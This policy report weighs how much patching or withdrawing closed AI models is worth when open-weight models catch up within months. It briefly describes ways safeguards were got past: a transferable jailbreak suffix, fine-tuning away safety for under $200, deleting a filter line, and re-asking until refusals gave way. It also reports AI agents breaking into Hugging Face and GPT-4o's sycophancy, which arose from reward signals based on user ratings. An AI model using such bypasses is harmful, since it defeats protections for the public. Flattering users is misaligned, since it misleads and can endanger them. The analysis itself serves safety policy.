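# Closed AI models can be patched or withdrawn: how much that is worth when open models catch up in months

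## What can be undone after a closed model is released

A developer can keep an AI model on its own computers and let people use it through a website or a programming interface (an API), or it can publish the model for anyone to download. This choice determines what the developer can still do if the model turns out to be dangerous after release.

Developers keep a closed model's weights on their own computers but let others download an open model's weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes weights as the numerical values that specify how a model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them until the model does its tasks well, and the paper puts the computing cost of this at $10–100 million for the strongest models of 2023. Somebody who obtains the finished weights pays none of that cost. They need suitable hardware and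 a comparatively simple program to run the model. With some skill, they can also train it further on data they choose (fine-tuning), which can remove behaviour that the developer put in.

In this report, a closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer and which others can use only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a looser label, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases marketed as "open" leave out the training data or the full code. Those omissions matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but much less for misuse, which requires only the weights.

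Some forms of release fall between closed and open, such as sharing the weights with selected researchers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places forms of release on a single scale and marks the point where a model counts as open-weight and its release becomes irreversible. A developer can pass that point unintentionally. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case, but they leaked onto the internet a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount. Theft of a closed model's weights could have the same result.

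### The corrections, from mild to severe

A correction is any change a developer makes to a released closed model to remove a danger. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists twenty such measures. Most of what follows concerns five kinds of correction.

The mildest response is to change a filter, a separate check on what goes into the model or comes out of it. A filter can block code that looks like malware, for example, and the developer can change it without changing the model's weights. But people also look for ways round filters. Seger and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed on two open-weight models, in which a string of characters added to a request makes the model comply. The same method worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which are all closed. A developer that relies on filters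 should expect to keep changing them.

The developer can also ban a person or group, by internet address or verified identity. Other users keep their service, but the developer has to know who is doing the harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who use a model through another company's application are harder to identify.

Retraining changes the model's weights so that it refuses a class of requests or does worse at them. O'Brien and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs but does not remove the underlying ability. Retraining is also slower than the two milder measures. The developer has to check that the repair works and has not caused a new fault.

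A developer can restrict access to a model by shutting out the general public and keeping it available to approved users. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company sharply limits how often most customers can query its model but leaves access unchanged for emergency services and energy firms.

Withdrawing a model takes it offline for some or all users. Companies have withdrawn minor products for minor reasons. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been up long enough for other businesses to build on it, and they worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once many businesses have built on it. A customer whose product breaks may switch to a competitor.

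In practice, a developer would combine these corrections. O'Brien and colleagues borrow the distinction between containment and remediation from computer security. The developer first stops the spread by banning the account or restricting access, then fixes the cause by retraining and testing the model before restoring service. The time needed therefore depends heavily on the type of correction.

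Nearly all of this ends when the weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer loses permanently: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. (Safeguards here means refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that are there to prevent misuse.) Taking the corrections one at a time:

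- A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but users can remove it. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, Seger and colleagues say, this meant deleting one line of code.
- Bans have no object, since a downloaded copy needs no account.
- The developer can retrain the model and publish the safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and people who are exploiting the flaw have every reason not to.
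- Restricting access or withdrawing the model means taking down the download page. Existing copies go on working, and their owners can pass them on.

Refusal training stays in the weights when a model is published, but a determined user can remove it. *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites an experiment that fine-tuned away the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Licence terms offer even weaker protection. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence forbade military use.

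The publisher of an open-weight model often runs its own hosted copy and can still apply every correction there, though this stops only people who haven't switched to another copy. A safeguard that an expert can remove may also still deter casual misusers, a point that *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds into a formal model of release decisions. But the developer can no longer change or withdraw the copies others have downloaded in response to something it learns later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Many users find this attractive, and AISI counts among the benefits of open weights that nobody can change or discontinue the model underneath a product.

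### Undoing a model and undoing a capability

If a developer learns that people are using its closed model to break into computer networks, it can take the model offline so that nobody outside the company can use it. Those people may still be able to get similar help, depending on what else is available to them.

Model reversibility is the ability to undo the release of a particular model, and a closed developer has it for as long as it keeps the weights to itself. Capability reversibility is the ability to make a capability unavailable again, whichever model supplies it. The developer has this only while no one else offers an adequate replacement.

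The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model of similar measured capability. Recent measurements range from about four months, on a general index kept by the research institute Epoch AI, to six or seven months for cyber skills, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag ends on the parity date, the day the open-weight model becomes available. After that date, withdrawing the closed model no longer removes the capability. The lag does not affect model reversibility, because a developer can withdraw its own model however far behind the nearest open-weight rival is.

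In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, only to a limited group of trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind and lacked meaningful safeguards. Anthropic could still have shut down Mythos Preview immediately, but that would not have stopped attackers from using their copies of GLM-5.3.

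Parity dates apply to individual capabilities, so a closed model may have some that have already passed and others that are a long way off. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided.

Even before open models catch up, a company that patches or withdraws its model removes a capability only if no other company supplies it. AISI names two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that both made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. If one developer had withdrawn its model that month, the capability would have remained available unless the other had done the same. Closed developers can agree to act together, and O'Brien and colleagues urge them to set up channels for doing so. But even together, they cannot patch or withdraw copies that are already on other people's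 machines.

Substitution happens when users, including malicious ones, move from a corrected closed model to another model. Published open weights are one route. Commey also lists independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Each gives misusers another chance to find a replacement early.

A developer cannot take back information that a user has already spread. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a user who gets a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it widely. Disabling the account or shutting down the model would then be too late, because other people would already have the design, though these corrections can still prevent another such case.

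### A timeline and a formula

The problem involves four dates. The developer releases a closed model at month 0. After a discovery delay, counted from release, it learns that people are misusing the model, and some time later its correction takes effect. The fourth is the parity date, when open models match the closed one, which may arrive before the correction takes effect.

The following formula calculates the harm that a correction prevents. The formula and its figures are this reference's own, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic and not estimated from data.

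V = h × [max(0, L − D − C) + s × (T − max(L, D + C))]

All times are in months from release or are lengths in months:

- V is the harm that the correction prevents.
- h is the harm per month that misuse of the closed model causes.
- L is the open-closed lag, so the parity date falls in month L.
- D is the discovery delay, and C is the time from discovery to a working correction.
- T is the horizon, the month at which the counting stops.
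- s is the share of misuse that does not move to the open-weight model once there is one.

The first term inside the brackets is the time between the correction and the parity date. During those months misusers have no open-weight substitute, so the correction prevents all of the harm. If the parity date comes first, this term is zero. The second term covers the rest of the period, when a substitute exists. Most misusers then switch to it, and the correction prevents only a share s of the harm.

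Consider a twelve-month horizon with s = 0.2, meaning that one fifth of misuse stops for good when the closed model is no longer available. If the lag is six months, discovery takes two months and correction takes half a month, the correction is in place at month 2.5. It prevents 3.5 months' worth of harm before the parity date and a fifth of the harm in the next six months, or 1.2 months' worth, for a total of 4.7 months' worth. If the lag is instead four months and discovery takes three, the correction prevents only half a month's worth of harm before parity and 1.6 months' worth in the following eight months, so the total drops to 2.1.

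| | L = 6, D = 2 | L = 4, D = 3 | L = 4, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before the correction | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Prevented before parity | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prevented after parity | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Harm that moves to the open model | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| V, total prevented | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

*Months' worth of harm, out of twelve, with C = 0.5, s = 0.2 and T = 12.*

The third column shows a developer that finds out only after the open-weight model has arrived. Its correction still prevents some misuse, but only because a fifth of the misusers do not switch to the open-weight model. The correction would prevent nothing if everyone switched (s = 0), while if nobody did (s = 1), the lag would drop out of the formula and V would be h × (T − D − C).

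Under the formula, as long as the correction arrives before parity, finding the problem a month sooner prevents one more month of harm, while an extra month of lag prevents 0.8 of a month (1 − s). Of the fall from 4.7 to 2.1, the two-month cut in the lag therefore accounts for 1.6 and the one month of slower discovery for 1.0. If the correction comes after parity, extra lag prevents no additional harm unless it moves the parity date past the correction. Developers have much more control over the speed of discovery than over the lag, which is a reason to care about that speed at least as much.

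These estimates depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that harm is constant from the first day. Real misuse probably grows as people learn what a model can do, in which case less harm occurs in the months before discovery than the table shows, and more in the months after parity. The second is that harm accumulates month by month, so the formula fits a single catastrophe badly.

The other assumption is that no one finds a substitute before the parity date. Commey's model is more realistic. It gives each type of actor a random wait for an adequate substitute, with a constant chance per unit of time of finding one, summed over all the routes to one. The illustrative baseline for sophisticated adversaries is an average wait of about 1.05 years. At that rate, such an adversary would have about a 38 per cent chance of having a substitute by month six, whether or not an open-weight model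 had been released. The parity date can also be too early. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run it, so many people can download such a model well before they can use it. Commey therefore insists that the lag between release dates is separate from the time a given actor needs to find a substitute, and reports that the latter has not been measured.

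The share s also averages over different kinds of adversaries. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who will look for a replacement, from opportunistic ones, who misuse whatever is easy to reach. Because s may be close to zero for a state agency and could be high for a bored teenager, an average of 0.2 might describe neither.

The formula also assumes that the correction completely stops misuse of the closed model, and it leaves out any harm the correction does to everyone else, including defenders. When an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the team finished the analysis on a copy of the open-weight GLM 5.2 that it ran itself.

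V also excludes anything people do before parity other than correcting the model. The months from a capability's first appearance in a closed model to its parity date are a preparation period, when defenders can find and fix weaknesses in ordinary software. These software fixes, which are separate from corrections to an AI model, keep protecting people after the parity date, whichever model an attacker uses.

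### Three positions

One view is that control over closed models keeps most of its value even when open-weight models catch up within months, because early corrections still prevent harm and many misusers will not switch. Another is that control provides only time to prepare, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". A third is that fast catch-up does little damage, since an open-weight model may add little to what attackers could already do and also helps defenders.

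They disagree about how long open models take to match closed ones on the capabilities that matter, and whether distillation or theft will shorten that lag. They also disagree about how much harm happens before a developer finds out, how many misusers move to another model when a closed one is corrected, and whether defenders use the months the lag gives them.

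## The view that control over closed models keeps most of its value

The main advocates of this view are companies that sell closed models, so they have a commercial reason to hold it. But AISI, which has no model to sell, shares their premise that control over published weights is lost permanently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same point in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. In September Anthropic added a comparison by Fasano and colleagues, who found that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3 at least 64 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. On this view, an open model can be as capable as a closed one and still be much more dangerous.

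OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a related warning in *The Defender's Window*, a post on his personal blog, a few weeks after the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities "only to trusted defenders", and that other companies had since published open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier". He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, his post of 17 August 2026 links to the launch page of GLM-5.3.

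The warning makes sense only if restricting closed models had been holding attackers back. But most of Brockman's post is a ten-step plan for defenders, so he could equally believe that control does little more than give them time. None of these texts sets out the whole case for control, but together they support four arguments for it.

### The newest capability is still under someone's control

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, and the most capable have consistently been closed. A new danger is therefore likely to appear first in a model that its developer can still patch or withdraw. This remains true even if open models catch up within months, because each new capability starts a new lag. When Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name outside China) launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already had stronger models. Z.ai's own figures in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* put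 GLM-5.3 at 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, compared with 78.0 for Claude Mythos 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers sometimes find a danger before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. An open-weight developer that tests before publishing can also hold a model back. But tests can miss dangers, and Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real networks. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can still act on what it learns after release. A government can also order the company to act, as in the US action against Claude Fable 5 covered in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks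 US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

The most capable model may not always be a closed one. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find and confirm vulnerabilities in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Mythos 5. A margin of less than one point in a vendor's own test is weak evidence, but it suggests that closed models can lose their lead on one skill while keeping it on another.

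A more serious problem is that the most capable model may not do the most harm. OpenAI concedes in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can do real damage with capable mid-tier systems. Control over the newest model helps against new kinds of attack but does much less about the growing number of attacks that last year's models already make possible.

### Many misusers will not go to the trouble of switching

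When a closed developer refuses or bans someone, that person has to find another model, get access to it and make it comply. Almost no one can run GLM-5.3 at home, because its 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A misuser can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, but either option takes some knowledge and probably leaves a payment record. The opportunistic misusers in Commey's model might well give up.

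They would not be giving up because of the price. AISI compared the cost of one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at the developers' advertised rates:

| Model | Weights | Approximate cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

These rates are for hosted access, so the buyer needs no hardware. The testers also had little trouble with refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

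A well-informed misuser therefore has good reason to leave a closed model even before its developer corrects anything. The others stay mostly out of habit and because they don't know where else to go. Their staying probably gives the developer's control some value, since most people use the product they already have, but nobody has measured how many misusers this stops. That value will fall as hosted open models become easier to use.

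### Account records let a developer trace and ban misusers

The developer of a closed model can record what each account asked for and when. After an attack, it can reconstruct what happened, look for other accounts that behave the same way, ban them all and warn the victims.

Much of what outsiders know about criminal use of AI comes from AI companies' usage logs. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on attackers who used AI agents to break into networks, one of them on an espionage campaign. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers were using its service. It would have had no logs if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

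A ban hurts more when it is harder to regain access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, so a banned customer loses a verified identity. Ordinary accounts are much easier to replace, and a criminal group needs only a few. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round its access controls and those of other US developers.

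The records still keep some of their value when the ban fails. A developer that has seen one attack knows what to look for in the next, so it discovers that one sooner. The benefit lasts only as long as attackers keep using the closed model.

### Faults in the model's own conduct

A model's behaviour can also harm people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI had to deal with this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI considered a possible risk to mental health.

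OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April the company began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching usage and feedback, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages), which reduced the problem quickly.
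- On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults on the way.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that all free users had the old version of GPT-4o back and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, and none had to install anything to get the old version.

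OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It later gave a more specific account. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

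OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the evaluations and user trial.

The open-closed lag hardly matters here. Few people who disliked the flattery would have looked for another model that flattered them, so s is close to 1 and the parity date drops out of the formula. Discovery and correction together took about five days, so over a twelve-month horizon the rollback prevented about 11.8 months' worth of harm. The figure would be the same if an open-weight model had matched GPT-4o on the day of the update.

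This is the most solid of the four arguments, but the control that let OpenAI repair GPT-4o for everyone within days had also let it spread the fault to everyone in two days, without advance notice. A business running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept the old version until it chose to change. The publisher of an open-weight model can also release a repaired version, and ordinary users, unlike misusers, have good reason to install it. A closed developer can deliver the repair faster and reach people who would never have updated by themselves.

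### The misusers who will switch

An objection to this view is that the people most worth stopping are also the most likely to switch to open models. Saxe argues that criminal and quasi-state groups gain from private AI agents that help with many tasks at once, and that they have no single bottleneck a better model would remove. An open-weight model lets them run such agents unmonitored, which is why he worries more about GLM-5.2 than about the more capable Mythos. A writer at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather governments tightened cybersecurity in public and private systems.

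An example shows how much this can weaken the argument from switching costs. Suppose that 90 casual misusers each cause one unit of harm a month and ten determined ones each cause 50. After the parity date, the developer withdraws its model, and all the casual misusers give up while the determined ones switch. The developer has stopped 90 per cent of the misusers but only 15 per cent of the harm (90 units out of 590). So s has to be a share of harm, because the share of misusers who give up would greatly overstate it.

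Defenders of control reply that until open models catch up, even a determined attacker has no open model of equal skill to switch to, so a patch in those months hinders experts as well as amateurs. After that, an attacker who switches still gets a weaker model than the newest closed ones. The balance of harm between experts and amateurs may also change. Security researchers did not quote figures such as 50 to one, and if AI does the difficult part of an attack, amateurs could cause a larger share of the damage. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes concern among researchers that hacking with AI is becoming cheaper and more accessible.

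The reply is convincing about the months before open models catch up, provided the developer finds the problem in time. The rest of it is weaker, because an attacker who needs only a mid-tier model loses little by switching, and cheap open models help amateurs as well. Control is therefore worth a great deal against organised attackers for a few months, but not much afterwards.

### Lengthening the lag

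If those months matter so much, a longer lag would be better. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening controls on chips and acting against distillation. In the formula's earlier example, where it takes two months to discover a problem and half a month to correct it, extending the lag from six months to twelve doubles the harm prevented within a year, from 4.7 months' worth to 9.5.

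Chip controls are meant to limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. But Chinese companies smuggle chips in and rent data centres in Southeast Asia. US law restricts the sale of the chips but not their remote use, so Anthropic wants the US to close that gap and spend more on enforcement.

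Distillation lets a laboratory get more out of the chips it has. Anthropic asks for a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal, and for help in sharing intelligence about them between companies. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also supports government action, because it finds gaps in enforcement that the private sector probably cannot close alone. An article at Just Security calls for using existing legal powers in phases.

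Amodei would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He does not want to ban open-weight models. In the Anthropic statement, he writes that a ban on their use by US businesses would miss the point because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

Developers of open-weight models can also lengthen the lag by publishing the weights later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. In the same example, two extra weeks prevent only about 0.4 months' worth of harm. The delay also gave Z.ai time to strengthen its safeguards, though critics told Baptista and Chen that safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can alter the model.

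A longer American lead over China would lengthen the lag between closed and open models only while the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American company, which can buy chips legally, could end the lag by publishing the weights of a strong model. A Chinese company that caught up but kept its weights private would shorten the American lead without giving attackers anything to download.

It is also unclear whether the controls work. Another article at Lawfare points out that the gap with China narrowed during three years of tightening chip restrictions, and suggests that the restrictions may have sped up the narrowing. Anthropic replies that the gap would have narrowed further without them, and notes that executives at Chinese laboratories name the chip shortage as a main constraint. The narrowing is compatible with both accounts, since nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed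 with free access to chips. But a lead of 12 to 24 months would require a sharp reversal, because on AISI's cyber tests open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026.

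## The view that control buys only time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that AI will soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. She also agrees that there are enough terrorists that some will try, that nobody can reliably stop them at present, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that the only safe course is to keep models with these capabilities from spreading at all.

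Her main example of that conclusion is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments and companies to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build safeguards into models. Toner is open to all three measures as ways to gain time. She objects to trying to deny access indefinitely, which she thinks would fail and would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

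### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Toner distinguishes two possible targets for policy. One is the strongest model at any given time. Training it always takes an enormous computing cluster, so a government can monitor the few companies that own one. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Misuse depends on models reaching a fixed level like this, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

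Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she thinks AI is developing this way.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the mechanism. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). A developer invests i dollars, hardware prices (f_h) determine how many calculations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms (f_a) determines how good a model those calculations produce. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects:

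- The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well.

Suppose a large company is the first to train a model with a dangerous capability. A medium-sized company can afford to do the same a while later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has something much stronger, so it usually still has a better model to defend with when the old capability spreads. The exception is a task on which performance can't get much better. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have had little room to improve and everyone else has caught up.

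Costs are falling fast. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Both figures amount to roughly a fourfold fall each year, or a halving every six months.

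At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million to match after six months, $25 million after a year and $100,000 after five years. A criminal group with $100,000 would have to wait five years to train its own. The wait shortens to months when a well-funded company matches the model and publishes the weights. If companies withheld their weights, denial would still fail, but more slowly, because the cost of training a matching model would still fall.

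### Kapoor's case that restriction gains a few months at most

Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years" between closed models and their open equivalents. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put the lag at a few months at most in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their estimate roughly fits the recent measurements of four to seven months.

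Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to do without, but AI has no physical equivalent. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences. Governments that wanted to keep the controls working would also have to keep adding new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these to include licences for new models and limits on open weights, and ask whether governments would also restrict where AI researchers can travel.

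Some people reply that open models keep up only because Chinese companies distil American ones, so the lag would grow if American companies cut them off. Kapoor has several answers:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic shuts out Chinese customers. The lag has not grown.
- Chinese developers have made real improvements of their own, and cutting them off might push them to make more.
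- Once one company shows that something is possible, others know where to put their effort. This happened with models that reason at length before answering, and again with coding agents.
- The main training methods are widely understood, and companies give away much of their plans in their job advertisements.
- People can improve an existing model without a large training run, by fine-tuning it, giving it more computing power per answer or writing better software around it to turn it into an agent.

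The first answer has the same weakness as the arguments about chip controls, because the lag might have shrunk faster without those defences. The last is the strongest, because it applies to weights that are already public, regardless of who trained them or how. Together the answers make it unlikely that distillation explains all of the narrow lag, but it could still explain a month or two, which matters when the total is about six months.

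### What defenders can do in the meantime

During Toner's adaptation buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already described such preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They call it adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread, and distinguish it from measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. This is similar to the distinction in climate policy between building sea walls and cutting emissions. Every correction to a closed model changes which capabilities are available, while fixing vulnerable software is adaptation.

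Adaptation can come in at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Bernardi and colleagues give examples for a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets, and for terrorists who use it to attack infrastructure:

| | Deceptive emails | Attack on infrastructure |
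|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details hard to find | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Use AI to find and repair software flaws |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

Toner's list of preparations for cyberattacks includes training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She warns that she is an expert in neither cybersecurity nor biosecurity, so the list is only a sketch. Much of it needs no AI, which sets her apart from people who hope that good models will be enough to counter bad ones.

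Preparation does not happen automatically. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Carrying out the response can take far longer than the other steps. Decades passed between wide understanding of the harm from smoking and measures to reduce it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments are especially slow because preparing for attacks requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to work together and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act, while an order to an AI company requires only the executive. A government under pressure will be tempted to give the order and neglect the preparation.

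### What follows for corrections

If Toner and Kapoor are right, a correction is worth as much as the defensive work done between the correction and the parity date. Suppose a closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer shuts attackers out in month 2.5, and an equally skilled open-weight model appears in month 6. If defenders repair 100 flaws a month in between, they close 350, which leaves 650 for attackers who use the open model. If defenders do nothing, the correction delays attackers by three and a half months but leaves them all 1,000 flaws.

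This also affects which correction a developer should choose. Withdrawing the model entirely takes it away from everyone, including defenders, and retraining it to refuse all hacking requests has much the same effect. Restricting it to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, lets the repairs continue while keeping attackers out.

But for ordinary crime, a correction can prevent harm, not just postpone it, even without defensive work. If a gang loses its best tool for three and a half months, the people it would have defrauded in that time are better off. The formula given earlier counts harm in this way. A correction is better described as postponing harm when a weakness stays open until somebody exploits it, or when the fear is of one catastrophic attack. Toner is writing mainly about catastrophes, and her conclusion holds for them, because the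 same attack is possible a few months later if nobody prepares.

Control may also get in the way of preparation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from upgrading cyber infrastructure. This could happen, but if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about why governments are slow, governments would probably neglect the upgrades anyway. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues instead that even a seven-month American lead is critical because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences. Kapoor would answer that the lead helps only if they use the time to do so. Attackers need only a model good enough to break into a hospital's network, so the existence of a better American model does not by itself protect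 the hospital.

### Dangers that nobody has noticed

Defenders can start preparing only once somebody recognises the danger. If open models lag by six months and it takes four to recognise the danger, defenders have two months left.

Pilz and colleagues write that without rigorous testing, developers may miss some dangerous capabilities until a model is widely available. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* explains why the risk of missing one is greater in biology. A model that can hack finds a flaw, writes the attack and runs it, so a tester can see whether it worked. A biological attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, and each new version of a model may help a little more with each of these without ever crossing a clear threshold. Test scores can also mislead. On SecureBio's own index of biological capability, some newer models score below older ones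 from the same family because they refuse more questions.

Developers may also notice a dangerous capability and not report it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that a company has little reason to report a dangerous biological capability if it expects a sudden ban and no rule requires it to report. Toner adds a case in which the capability never appears first in a closed model, because somebody invents a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Kapoor's point about improving existing models makes this case seem more likely.

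Toner's main reply is to look for warning signs earlier. Companies can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and the trend may give warning before any model is good enough to matter. The preparation period can then be longer than the lag, because it starts before the closed model's release. SecureBio wants independent evaluators to have proper access to models, standard tests that make scores comparable, and a rule that unverified users do not get advanced biological capabilities by default. That rule would help even when the tests miss a dangerous capability, because fewer people could misuse it.

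These measures would shorten the discovery delay, but testers mostly find what they are looking for. Preparation that does not depend on predicting the attack is better protection against a complete surprise. For example, a hospital with backup power copes better with a blackout regardless of which model the attackers used or which flaw they found.

### Defences that take years

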